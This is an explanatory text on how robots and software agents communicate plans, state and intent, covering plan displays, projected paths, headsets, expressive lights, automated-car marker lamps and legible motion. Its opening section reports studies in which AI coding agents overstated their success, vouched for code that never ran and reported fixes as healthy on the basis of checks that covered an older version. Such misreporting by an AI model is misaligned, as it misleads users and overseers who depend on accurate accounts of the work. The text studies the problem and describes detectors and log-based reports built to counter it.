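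The researchers also analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. The rest included wrong counts, results credited to the wrong version of a program, and causes that the agent hadn't established. Agents often made these errors while doing genuine work. After a 19-millisecond test with a simulated client, one agent told the user that a plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it with the real program. Another agent reported that the live service was running its fix and was healthy, but the health check had covered an older version.

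Dealing with such an error took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded computer time (the median was under six minutes). These figures cover only errors that a user noticed.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) studied coding agents that built and improved other agents, and checked their final reports against records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent had vouched for code that never ran in its final form. The difference is only suggestive because there were so few reports, but it gives reviewers a reason to check claims of success first.

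Software can do part of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that separates a report into claims and compares each with the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The detector's underlying language model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. They scored the results against their own annotations, so any errors the detector shares with the annotators wouldn't show up in these scores.

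### Tying the text to the execution

A checker works best when the agent's software has kept the right records. In the warehouse, an engineer could arrange this in four steps:

1. **Bind the plan to the execution.** Store each planned step as a record with a number, an action and a condition for completion. The software allows the robot to lift the crate only after the label scanner has returned a matching code. The model can still revise the plan, but it has to submit the revision as a new version before acting on it. This also gives people something definite to approve or change where the interface lets them edit plans.
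2. **Log departures.** The software compares every action with the current step and records any that the agent skips, reorders or adds, together with the event that came before. It has to include extra actions, which the check used by Oota and colleagues allows. If a departure affects someone nearby, such as a switch from shelf A to shelf B, the robot announces it immediately.
3. **Build the final report from the log.** The software fills in the status of each step and the evidence for it. The language model may turn these entries into readable sentences, but a checker rejects any claim without an entry behind it. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success also specify which version of the work it concerns, how the agent checked it and what remains unverified.
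4. **Mark inference as inference.** "The scale reads 12 kilograms" is an observation, while "the crate is full" is a conclusion from it. The agent's reasons need a label too. The log can prove that the model wrote "aisle 1 is closed" before it turned, but not that this sentence caused the turn.

Strict binding suits steps where an omission could cause serious problems, such as the label check. For routine driving, it would force the model to submit a revision at every obstacle, so the engineer might let the robot choose its own path and log only changes of aisle. Yang and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested how reports that include their evidence affect readers' decisions.

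Suppose the scanner fails, and a supervisor authorises the robot to continue without it. A report written only to sound complete might read, "I checked and delivered the crate." A report based on the log would read: "I delivered a crate from shelf A at 14:32. I did not check the label, because the scanner did not respond. It is probably the crate ordered, judging by its position on the shelf." The packer then knows to read the label before sealing the box.

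## Showing plans on screens and in the surroundings

A display can keep a plan in view so people can check it whenever they need to, whereas a spoken plan is gone after a few seconds and a written one scrolls out of sight as a conversation continues. A display can also show each part of the plan where it applies, for example with a line on the floor of the aisle the warehouse robot is about to enter. If the display is interactive, people can change the plan directly. A supervisor can drag the robot's route from aisle 1 to aisle 3 instead of describing the change in a sentence that the robot might misinterpret.

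Language-model agents often fail to keep to their plans, and displaying a plan doesn't make them keep to it. The display is useful only if it draws on the same record that the agent's software executes, and updates when that record changes.

### One task from proposal to completion

Some software agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built around a plan that the user can see and edit. A planner writes the plan, and another component turns each step into clicks and keystrokes.

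An example of a suitable user for Plover is a compliance analyst who has to copy figures from a spreadsheet and a PDF report into a long form. She describes the task, and Plover proposes a list of steps marked "draft". She can edit the steps, ask for another version or approve the plan, which locks it. While the agent works, a timeline shows which steps are complete, active or failed. A live picture of the screen and short descriptions of the latest actions appear beside the timeline. She can open a drawer to see the full logs.

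If the agent types a figure into the wrong field, the analyst can write a correction, edit the remaining steps or circle the right field on the screenshot. All six people who tried an early prototype found marking the screenshot more precise than words alone for this kind of correction, but several were unsure how their marks would affect the plan. Plover now responds to a correction by showing a proposed revision next to the current plan, with a summary of the steps that differ. The analyst can inspect the revision before accepting it.

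A revision applies only to work the agent hasn't done yet. Venkatesan and colleagues write the plan at time t as P_t = (C_t, U_t), where C_t is the list of completed steps and U_t the list of pending ones. The planner may change one pending step, a short sequence or all of them, but it must satisfy

C_{t+1} = C_t.

This rule stops the agent from starting over after every correction, and it keeps the history accurate. It doesn't undo anything, so the wrong figure is still in the form and the revision has to include a new step that removes it.

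Plover can also propose a revision when it gets stuck. It looks for repeated actions, such as clicking the same button, and for a screen that has not changed between them. Either sign alone could be harmless, since an agent may have good reason to retry an action or wait for a page to load. When both occur, Plover stops, marks the step as failed and suggests a recovery step with a short reason.

At the end, the analyst sees a completed timeline and a branching history of the plan's versions, each labelled with its cause. The timeline shows that the agent finished its steps, but she still has to compare the form with the spreadsheet and the report to know the figures are right.

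### How many failures a person could repair

Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 browser and office software tasks from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. They chose tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. Plover completed 12 without help, partly completed 10 and failed 16.

The first author then reran those 26 tasks and intervened when something went wrong. This improved the result in 23 tasks, with 17 complete successes and six partial ones. Interventions averaged 2.04 per task. A typical intervention was a sentence or two of guidance, a mark on the screenshot or an edit to a few steps, and took less than 30 seconds, not counting the time needed to notice the mistake.

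In the study, an expert rescued many failed tasks with small corrections. Venkatesan and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound because the expert had helped design the system. An ordinary user might not notice a mistake as early or know which correction would work.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the plan. The expert could see the live screen, give advice in words and rely on Plover's automatic recovery. To measure the plan's effect, researchers would need a comparison group with the same tools but no visible plan. They would also need to repeat the tasks without any help, because Plover might complete some on a second attempt. It had completed 12 tasks unaided that were included because another setup had failed at them.

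The remaining failures suggest that some problems need attention before the agent starts. In 12 of the 26 tasks, the agent had drifted from what the user wanted. Four of these cases began with a mistake in the plan, including two of the three tasks that the expert couldn't improve. By the time the expert intervened, later steps depended on the original mistake, so local corrections weren't enough.

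Such mistakes can be hard to see in a list of steps, because someone who checks only whether each step makes sense would miss an omitted one. In a separate test of 25 tasks without human help, Plover's plans scored 0.97 out of 1 for whether the agent could carry out their steps, but only 0.62 for covering the phases of a reference run and 0.41 for putting those phases in the same order. The reference runs came from partly random exploration, so a plan that differed from one wasn't necessarily wrong.

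### Plans as graphs

A list also doesn't show which steps depend on each other. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner called AMBIPOM, which divides a question among four software agents that specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. The user sees a chat panel beside a graph of the plan. Each box is a subtask, and each arrow shows which result passes from one subtask to the next. For example, to find the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces, the plan might be to identify the players, look up where each was born and pass both places to a calculation.

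Two earlier systems, Cocoa and Magentic-UI, display a plan as a sequence of steps that users can add, edit or remove. He and colleagues wanted to know whether people would benefit from more powerful ways to edit. They compared two versions of AMBIPOM, both of which showed the graph:

- The basic version had tools that earlier systems already offered. Users could comment on the whole plan or edit individual boxes and arrows by hand.
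- The full version also let them comment on a selected part of the plan, merge several boxes into one or split one into two. A language model could do the merging and splitting for them.

Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory each corrected eight faulty plans, four with each version. They reached the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the full one (calculated from the reported success rates). Tasks took just over eight minutes on average with either version. People found editing the graph less demanding with the full version, but they performed about 45 operations per task, compared with 30 with the basic one. With so few participants, the difference in success could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra tools produced better plans. The study also can't show whether seeing the plan helps, because everyone could see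 the graph.

Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and correct the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. People often used a written comment to make a large change, then fixed the details by hand. They considered comments on the whole plan easy but risky, because the language model might change parts that were already right.

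A second experiment supports their caution only in part. He and colleagues gave a language model faulty plans and written instructions for correcting them. When it revised only the selected part, the rest of the plan stayed intact and the revised part could be reconnected to it in 98% of cases. But the resulting plan's structure was, on average, further from the correct one than after a full rewrite. On mathematics problems, plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote them in full, 55% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part, and 66% when it rewrote only that part but could also read the rest. Without the rest of the plan, the model did especially badly when the correction required adding a step (13% versus 86% for a full rewrite) or merging parallel steps (2% versus 76%).

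The planner in these tests was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Still, after a local repair, the software should check both the changed step and how it fits with the rest of the plan. If a supervisor replaces "lift the crate from A" with "lift the crate from B", the software should detect that the next step still tells the robot to scan the label on A. Plover reduces this risk by giving its planner the full history of the plan even when only one step needs to change.

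### Paths on the floor

The natural place for a robot to show its plan is often the space it will move through. A projector on the robot can draw its route on the floor a few metres ahead. The software takes the planned path from the robot's map, calculates where it falls in the projector's field of view and corrects the image for the angle of the beam. Everyone nearby can see the route without a screen or headset. The colleague with the trolley could see a line bending towards shelf A before the robot turned.

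*Spatial Augmented Reality as a Method for a Mobile Robot* (2014) evaluated a robot that projected arrows and a simplified map. In *That's on my mind!* (2015), Chadalavada and colleagues put a projector on a robotic forklift to show its path and the area it was about to occupy. They had people encounter the forklift in realistic situations and concluded that even this simple information improved people's response to it.

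People's movements are better evidence than their opinions that they use such a display. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) summarises a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which people walking near a projected path moved towards the wall earlier and didn't stop. It also reports that Chadalavada and colleagues found people choosing a safer route when the robot projected its intentions. People may have used the projections to predict where the robot would go, or they may have moved aside early because a robot that lights up the floor made them wary. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing a projected path with a light of the same size and brightness that doesn't indicate direction.

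### Paths in a headset

An augmented-reality headset adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the real world. It can show a path in three dimensions, which suits drones and robot arms, but only the wearer sees it.

In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) used a headset to show where a drone was about to fly. Participants carried out a task while the drone flew near them. According to Wei's seminar slides on the study, sixty people were divided evenly among four display designs and a control group. The control group wore the same headset without the graphics, so the device's weight and novelty can't explain the differences. IEEE Spectrum's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers* reports that a design called NavPoints produced the best performance and was the most popular. An arrow worked reasonably well but gave less detail. A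 third design turned the drone into a giant eyeball that looked where it was going. One participant understood the direction but found the eyeball unnerving.

*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) measured how accurately people could judge a robot arm's planned movement. A person wearing the headset sets a target for the arm and sees the planned path as a trail of virtual arms. The wearer can ask for another path if this one looks wrong, and the robot moves only after the wearer says "move".

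For the experiment, 32 people judged whether 14 prepared arm movements would hit blocks on a table. Everyone used three methods:

| Method | What people saw | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | Virtual arms over the real table | 76% | 12.0 seconds |
| Monitor | Virtual arms and a 3D scan of the table | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| No display | The real arm moving, with a stop button | 60% | Not comparable |

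*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) compared a headset with a monitor and with no display. People were significantly more accurate with the headset than with either alternative, and they took 38% less time than with the monitor. The paper gives the saving as 62% because it divides the difference by the shorter time. People weren't significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no display, even though everyone did the test without a display first and so had some practice before using the monitor.

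Seeing the path in its real location probably helped, but the two displays differed in other ways. Headset users could walk around the table, while monitor users had to turn the view with a mouse and keyboard, which many found awkward. The monitor also showed a scan of the blocks rather than the blocks themselves.

Half the movements led to a collision, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People wearing the headset still misjudged one movement in four, so software should check for collisions even when a person has approved the movement. The graphics also drifted by several centimetres during long use, which can make a blocked path look clear when the gap is narrow. Better tracking could reduce this drift, but the display should at least show when its alignment is uncertain.

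### How much to show

A display that shows every detail of a plan becomes hard to read. Rosen and colleagues first tried animating a robot arm's planned movement, but people had to watch the animation several times. Showing every position at once looked cluttered. A line tracing only the gripper's path would have been clear, but it wouldn't have shown whether the elbow would hit something. Rosen and colleagues settled on showing the arm at a few positions along the path, shaded from light to dark to indicate direction.

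Plans made of logical conditions have the same problem. *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool called Fresco that displays what each action requires and changes. To reduce clutter, Fresco greys out any condition whose removal would leave the plan optimal. In the paper's example, it greys out 11 of the 30 conditions. The warehouse robot could use the same test to decide what to show a supervisor. "Aisle 1 is closed" would stay prominent because the robot would otherwise take aisle 1, while the charger's location would be greyed out.

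How much to show also depends on what the user is doing. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 agents, interviewed eight practitioners and tested the resulting list of design considerations with 20 users. They distinguish between people who watch an agent work and people who leave it running while they do something else. Someone watching can follow each action, but someone who has stepped away mainly needs a notification when the agent finishes or needs a decision.

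Boateng, Zhang and Zhang (2023) argue in *Implicit Projection* that explicit projections can interrupt the teamwork they are meant to support. They propose virtual shadows as a less intrusive cue.

### Which steps need approval

An approval button protects people only if they read what they are approving. Participants in AMBIPOM's study checked intermediate results carefully at first, but later accepted answers that merely looked plausible. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, and He and colleagues attribute the change to fatigue. Participants' trust in the automatic editing tools also grew over the same period. Venkatesan and colleagues warn that a visible plan may encourage users to accept an agent's progress too readily.

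One remedy is to ask less often. Liang and colleagues suggest showing the risk or impact of an action and asking for permission when it is high. The warehouse robot shouldn't need approval to steer around a pallet, but it might need approval to enter an aisle closed for repairs. When it asks, the robot should state the consequence ("two people are working in this aisle") rather than just the next step ("enter aisle 4"). The colleague with the trolley needs to know the robot's route but shouldn't have to approve anything, because they aren't responsible for it.

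An approval should also apply to only one version of the plan. If the supervisor approves a route through aisle 3 and the robot switches to aisle 4, the approval doesn't cover the new route. Software can store the plan's version number with the approval and prompt the supervisor again only if a change affects a step that required permission.

### How to mark changes

People who have already read a plan need to see what changed without rereading it all. Plover puts the old and new plans side by side. AMBIPOM summarizes the changes in the chat, such as which boxes it added or removed. He et al. also recommend previewing how an edit affects its connections and warning about any that no longer match. For the warehouse robot, "now going to B instead of A" is more useful to the colleague than "step 3 updated", because it identifies the shelf they should avoid.

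The display also has to update promptly when the plan changes. Suppose the robot switches from A to B five metres down the 12-metre aisle, seven seconds before it reaches the shelves. As before, the colleague needs two seconds to understand the change and four to steer the trolley. If the display updates immediately, they have a second to spare. If it updates two seconds late, they don't have enough time, and until then the display directs them towards the shelf the robot is about to use. The robot should therefore stop showing the old path as soon as it abandons that path, even if the new one isn't ready, and slow down until it can show where it is going.

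A displayed plan can also become outdated when someone acts outside it. Plover lets users take over the mouse and keyboard, but it doesn't yet add what they do to the plan. If the analyst corrects the incorrect figure herself, the plan may still contain a step to correct it. The software could pause after every manual change, compare the screen with the pending steps and ask her to confirm which are still needed.

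## Signalling state and intent with lights

People can see a lamp from the far end of an aisle and take in its colour or rhythm at a glance, whereas they have to stand close to a screen to read it, and a headset shows a path only to its wearer. But a lamp carries only a few distinct messages, and people must know or guess what each signal means.

*Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2020) gives the fullest account of how to design a code of light signals. It describes the lights on CoBot, a robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around a university building. CoBot can't press lift buttons or load objects, so it asks passers-by for help. Unlike speech, a light can stay on for as long as CoBot needs help, and people down the corridor can see it.

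Designers can borrow meanings from traffic lights and household devices, but they still have to test them on a robot. *The Power of Color* (2018) says that systematic, empirically grounded use of lights to show a robot's state is rare.

### From a robot's state to a light

CoBot's software turns its state into a light in five steps:

1. **Define the states that matter to people.** The software tracks variables such as the robot's task, location and battery level. Logical rules combine them into state features. For example, CoBot is "asking for help at an elevator" if its task is "ask" and its location is an elevator.
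2. **Add any quantity worth showing.** The software pairs a state feature s with a list of variables v_s, written ⟨s, v_s⟩. While CoBot escorts someone, the pair is ⟨escorting, percentage of the route completed⟩.
3. **Group similar states.** Escorting and charging both count as progress towards a known goal. Obstacles, faults and interruptions by a user all count as interrupted tasks. Waiting for a lift, for an object or for confirmation all count as waiting for a person.
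4. **Choose one state if several are true.** A preference function φ takes the set of true features and returns the one to show. Being blocked takes priority over asking for help at a lift, which takes priority over escorting.
5. **Translate the state into an animation.** The software describes an animation as ⟨sh, p_sh, j_start, j_end⟩, where sh is the shape of the signal over time, p_sh holds settings such as colour and speed, and the last two terms are the first and last lamps that show it.

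The state determines the signal's shape and default settings, and the quantity adjusts them. CoBot's body has a strip of 91 lamps, so an escort that is 40% complete could light the first 36 in green and leave the other 55 in the background colour. A simple blink needs a period T and the fraction D of each period for which the lamp is bright:

I(t) = I_max for 0 ≤ t < DT, and I_min for DT ≤ t < T.

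With T = 2 seconds and D = 0.5, the lamp is bright for one second and dim for the next.

Grouping states reduces the number of light signals but hides differences between the states. CoBot shows the same signal for a person in its path and a broken sensor, so someone might step aside for a robot that needs a technician. CoBot also says "Please excuse me" when something blocks it, which helps people tell the two cases apart. The published rule for faults needs correcting before reuse, because it marks a working component as 1 and a faulty one as 0 but reports a fault if any value is 1.

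The software also finishes one cycle of an animation before it starts another. With a two-second cycle, the light can be up to two seconds out of date. The same delay left the colleague too little time when the warehouse robot's display updated late. Urgent changes should therefore interrupt the cycle.

### Choosing the animations

Baraka, Paiva and Veloso (2015), in *Expressive lights for revealing mobile service robot state*, asked people which lights suited a robot in three situations: waiting for help at a lift, being blocked by a person and escorting someone. The extended study had 38 participants, all with expertise in robotics, design or engineering, and eight of them had developed CoBot. For each situation, participants watched videos of three light patterns, most at three speeds, and picked the most suitable. They then chose a colour from still images.

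The final design was:

| State | Light | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a person | Soft blue, in a slow siren-like pattern | Repeats every 2 seconds |
| Blocked | Red, brightening quickly and fading slowly | Repeats every 1.5 seconds |
| Making progress | A green bar that fills upwards over faint dark blue | Follows the task |

Support for these choices varied. Red received 53% of the votes for "blocked", and soft blue received 39% for "waiting". The preference for the "blocked" pattern was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). Its final period was the slowest option, although more of the people who chose this pattern preferred a one-second cycle.

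Red and green was the most popular colour combination for the progress bar, with 27%, but in use the red confused people who had learned that it meant "blocked". People with the most common form of colour blindness also find red and green hard to tell apart. Baraka and Veloso therefore replaced the red background with dark blue. The study had not revealed the conflict between the two uses of red because participants judged each situation separately, so designers should also test all the signals together.

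A second strip around CoBot's base lights up on the left or right before a turn, and the rest of that strip shows speed, with green for slow, orange for medium and red for fast. Red therefore still has two meanings, "blocked" on the body and "moving fast" on the base. The robot can't be both at once, but a newcomer has to know which strip they are looking at. The "waiting" light is also close to CoBot's default, a steady soft blue, so people may not be able to tell them apart at a very brief glance.

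### Whether people understood the lights and helped

*Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions* (Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso, 2016) tested whether people could read the lights without training. It used videos of nine situations, three for each type of signal, with no speech or readable screen. In one, CoBot stands still after someone has taken coffee from its basket, because it is waiting for them to confirm that the delivery is over.

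Forty-two people watched all nine videos online, half with the lights on and half with them off. After each video they chose one of four explanations for what the robot was doing. Those who saw the lights were right 76% of the time, compared with 56% of the time for those who didn't (p < 0.0007). The benefit didn't differ significantly between situations, even though the designers had chosen the animations for only three of them.

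But picking from four explanations is easier than working out a light's meaning unaided. The study also excluded colour-blind people, so its results don't show how well they would understand the lights. People who saw the lights were no more confident in their answers, and their trust in CoBot was not significantly higher. However, they disagreed more strongly with a statement that the videos had reduced their trust in robots. Baraka and Veloso interpret this as a larger increase in trust, but someone whose trust hadn't changed would also disagree.

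A third study measured whether the lights made people more likely to help CoBot. The robot stood by a lift with a request on its screen to press the "up" button, and an observer recorded whether passers-by did so. With the lights on, 17 of 30 people (57%) pressed the button, compared with 7 of 30 (23%) with the lights off, a significant difference (p = 0.007). Much of the difference came from one floor, where seven of ten people helped with the lights on and one of ten with them off. On the other two floors combined, 10 of 20 people helped with the lights on and 6 of 20 with them off.

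The lights may have helped because people understood them or because they drew attention to the screen. Baraka and Veloso think both contributed. Comparing the lights with an equally noticeable but meaningless animation could separate the two effects.

The researchers also left out people who passed while someone else was waiting for the lift, because bystanders might have expected each other to help. The result therefore applies to people who met the robot without others waiting nearby. A light visible from every side doesn't indicate who should respond. In a busy warehouse, a robot could flash its light to attract attention, then ask a particular person for help by voice.

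### Showing direction

Lights are well suited to showing direction because the position of a lit lamp can indicate it. In *Communicating directionality in flying robots*, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015) explored ways for small drones to show people nearby where they intend to fly. Baraka and Veloso describe the result as an array of lamps that shows a drone's direction of travel. They contrast it with CoBot's lights, which show more abstract states such as waiting.

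A position code needs less explanation than a colour code, such as the green lamp that the colleague misread earlier, provided the robot always lights the side it is moving towards and never the side it is leaving free. The designer still has to consider where people stand. If the warehouse robot lights the lamps on its left, a colleague behind it sees them on the left and one facing it sees them on the right, but both can see which side of the aisle the lamps are on. The word "left" on a screen would be ambiguous.

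A turn light shows only a direction, though. If shelves A and C are both on the left, the colleague still doesn't know which one the robot will use. The robot can name the shelf or show its goal through the path it takes.

### Marker lamps on automated vehicles

A lamp on an automated car can show who is in control or what the car is about to do. A marker lamp shows that automated driving is on, and it stays lit whether or not the car brakes. A yielding lamp signals that the car will give way. The UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety recommends that highly automated vehicles communicate both their status and intention, but the turquoise lamps that regulators are considering show only status.

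Mercedes developed lamps to show when a car is being driven by Drive Pilot, a system that lets the driver do other things until it asks them to take over. Tweakers' *Mercedes-auto's krijgen in VS markeringslichten voor zelfrijdende functie* reports that the company chose turquoise because it differs from existing vehicle, traffic and emergency lights. The lamps would help police tell whether a driver watching a video is allowed to. They might also prepare other road users for a car that drives more cautiously than a person would.

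By early November 2026, the rules still varied widely:

- **United States.** The existing federal standard forbids extra lamps that make the required ones less effective. On 23 October the road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed a standard for optional cyan lamps. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, at least one would have to be visible from the front, the rear and each side, and none could be brighter than the parking lights. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Otomobillere yeni aydınlatma rengi* adds that the lamps would shine steadily and switch off when a person has to watch the road again. The proposal is open for comment until 26 November. Nevada had already given Mercedes permission to use the lamps on production cars, and California on development cars.
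- **UN regulations.** These apply in many countries outside the United States, but the one on marker lamps is still a draft. A June version, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), prepared by an association of lighting experts, made the lamps mandatory and banned manual switches. The September revision by GTB sets requirements for vehicles that have the lamps and tentatively allows countries to prohibit them.
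- **Germany.** Mercedes has a permit to test the lamps until July 2028, as Interia's *Jest zgoda na nowe obowiązkowe światła. Dojdzie kolor turkusowy* reports. It is not a general approval.
- **China.** The national standard allows only white, yellow, amber and red lights on ordinary cars. auto motor und sport's *China verbietet Mercedes-Idee* reports that an explicit ban on turquoise and blue lamps has applied to newly registered cars since 27 July 2026. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China’s MIIT bars automakers from offering blue ADAS indicator lamps* is more cautious, describing a ban from August as likely.

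The Chinese case shows how a colour code can lose its meaning. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith found turquoise lamps on showroom cars that had only driver-support features, which require a person to supervise the car at all times. Smith argues in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that nobody can rely on the colour if such cars also display it. A police officer who saw a driver asleep in a car with its turquoise lamps on wouldn't know whether the car was driving itself.

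Even an accurate marker lamp could make other drivers behave worse. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment on the US proposal warning that drivers may cut in front of marked cars because they expect those cars to brake. This is only a prediction, but a trial could test it by comparing how people drive around the same cars with the lamps on and off.

### Lamps that show a car is yielding

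A pedestrian needs to know whether a car will stop, and a turquoise marker lamp doesn't show that. Someone who thinks the lamp means the car has seen them may step in front of a car that hasn't detected them. A lamp that signals yielding would show whether the car intends to stop, but a mistake could be more dangerous.

In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 10 metres a second turns on its yielding lamp 30 metres from a crossing but doesn't brake, so it arrives three seconds later. A pedestrian needs 2.5 seconds to cross its lane. If they set off as soon as the lamp comes on, they clear the lane with half a second to spare, but if they take a second to react, they are still in front of the car when it arrives.

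If the car had braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, it would have lost a quarter of its speed in the first second and stopped after 20 metres. The pedestrian could have checked the lamp against this change in speed. Engineers can make the lamp more reliable by lighting it only after the car has detected the pedestrian and started to brake. If the car can no longer stop in time, the lamp should go out immediately, but the pedestrian may already be in the road.

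A car that slows without lighting its lamp is also ambiguous. It may be yielding with a broken lamp, or slowing for a turn. People who have learned to wait for the lamp may hesitate, and those who rely on the braking may step out in front of a car that is about to speed up again.

Even an accurate lamp signal can mislead when several road users see it. If the car stops for a person on the left kerb, a cyclist approaching from the right sees the same lamp and may assume that the car has detected them too. A signal that means "this car is stopping" is safer than one that means "cross now", because other traffic, such as a second car in the next lane, may not be stopping. An experiment with one pedestrian, one car and a lamp that is always right can't reveal these problems.

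### Making the code robust

Marker lamps depend heavily on colour because the proposals require a steady light. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a proposal to the UN's working group that rules out flashing and allows dimming only at night. The proposal would also switch the lamp off on whichever side the direction indicator is flashing, so that the two signals don't interfere with each other. Keeping marker lamps steady leaves flashing patterns available for urgent signals, but gives people who see turquoise poorly few other cues for recognising the lamps.

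A robot that works indoors can give each message a different position or rhythm as well as a different colour. CoBot's progress bar would still be readable in black and white, but "waiting" and "blocked" would be harder to distinguish because both lights pulse and their periods differ by only half a second. CoBot's speed display would lose most of its meaning. Designers can find such problems early by viewing the signals in greyscale, and should then test them with colour-blind people.

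A light's brightness has to suit its surroundings. The UN draft from June requires front marker lamps to emit 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 by night, because a lamp bright enough to see in sunlight can dazzle people in the dark. CoBot uses a bright strip so that people can see it in sunlit corridors, and diffusers that make the light visible from all sides.

Finally, people must be able to tell when a lamp's signal is no longer reliable. If the warehouse robot's main computer crashes, a separate lamp controller might keep signalling "turning left" while the robot stands still. The computer should therefore send the controller a new message every fraction of a second, and the controller should switch to a distinct fault signal if the messages stop. Turning the lamps off would be a poor fault signal if the robot also turns them off when it has nothing to report.

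## Showing a goal through movement

People have to learn what a lamp means, but they read goals into movement without being taught. If the warehouse robot drifts towards the right side of the aisle, the colleague will guess that it is heading for something on the right, whether or not anyone designed the drift as a signal.

A robot can show its goal with a gesture, such as stopping to point at shelf B, or by shaping a movement its task already requires, such as the drive to B, so that the goal becomes clear early. Dragan and Srinivasa note that the same mathematics covers both. With a gesture, the observer infers which object the robot is pointing at instead of where it is going. Shaping the drive is harder because the path must also reach the shelf, avoid obstacles and not take too long.

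### Inferring a goal from part of a path

In 2013, Dragan and colleagues proposed a model of how an observer infers a goal from a movement that isn't finished. Let S be the robot's starting point, Q its current position and C(S→Q) the cost of the path so far. V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to a possible goal G. The model has three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of G given the path so far is proportional to P(S→Q | G) × P(G). P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved.
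2. The observer expects efficient movement but allows for some waste, so the probability of a path is proportional to exp(−cost). This is the rule the colleague used earlier to infer a preference from a detour.
3. P(S→Q | G) is the share of all paths from S to G that begin with the part the observer has seen, with cheaper paths counting for more. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so the model uses only the cheapest way to finish from Q and the cheapest way to travel from S.

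Together these give

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. That leaves exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)), which is larger the more progress the robot has made towards G.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts at (0, 0), shelf A is at (−1, 4) and shelf B is at (1, 4), with all distances in metres (the layout is invented). The robot is going to B, the cost is the distance it travels, and the colleague initially thinks the shelves are equally likely. Both are 4.12 metres from the start, so only the remaining distances matter. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the robot is 2.06 metres from B and 2.50 from A. The colleague's belief in B is then

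exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)) ≈ 0.61.

If the robot bends its path through (1.5, 2) instead, it is still 2.06 metres from B at that point but 3.20 metres from A, and the belief rises to 0.76. The whole path is 0.44 metres (11%) longer.

### Scoring a whole path

A path that reveals its goal in the last half-metre is of little use to someone steering a trolley. The legibility score therefore averages the observer's belief in the true goal G* over the whole movement and gives the early part more weight:

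Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A simple choice of weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so that the weight falls steadily to zero at the end. For three paths to B, each made of straight lines at constant speed, this gives:

| Path goes through | Belief in B at that point | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), the straight path | 0.61 | 4.12 m | 0.58 |
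| (1.5, 2) | 0.76 | 4.56 m | 0.64 |
| (3, 2) | 0.84 | 6.43 m | 0.70 |

To find a legible path, a program can start with the most efficient one and repeatedly adjust it to raise its legibility score. When two goals are side by side, the path curves away from the wrong one. Animators also exaggerate movements to make intentions clear, but Dragan and Srinivasa didn't program a rule about exaggeration, which results from raising the score.

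The score alone doesn't limit the exaggeration. The path through (3, 2) scores best in the table even though it is 56% longer than the straight one, and a wider bend would make B look slightly more likely. Dragan and Srinivasa show that, for a commonly used cost based on squared speed, the program can keep improving the score indefinitely in a scene like this. Long before that, real observers would stop interpreting the motion as the model assumes and decide that the robot was broken or doing something else.

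The solution is to maximise legibility subject to C(path) ≤ β, where β is the highest cost the designer allows. If β is 4.6 metres, the robot can bend through (1.5, 2) but not through (3, 2). *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested such a limit with people who had no experience of the robot. Exaggeration within the limit made the goal significantly easier to recognise, but beyond it the path became confusing and people were significantly less confident about what the robot intended. An engineer can set β by running a similar test to find where further exaggeration stops helping.

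### Why the expected path can be unclear

In this model, the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. This path leaves the robot's goal unclear at first if the lowest-cost paths to other goals start in nearly the same way. In the warehouse, the straight paths to A and B are only half a metre apart after the first metre up the aisle. The closer together the shelves are, the further the robot has to depart from the expected path to show which one it is heading for.

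The probabilities also depend on distance. If the warehouse layout were twice as large in every direction, the straight path would give B a probability of 0.71 at its midpoint rather than 0.61. In a small space, a path towards the wrong shelf wastes so little effort that the observer can't rule it out. The model's results therefore depend on how heavily it penalises each metre, and an engineer has to fit that penalty to the judgements of real observers.

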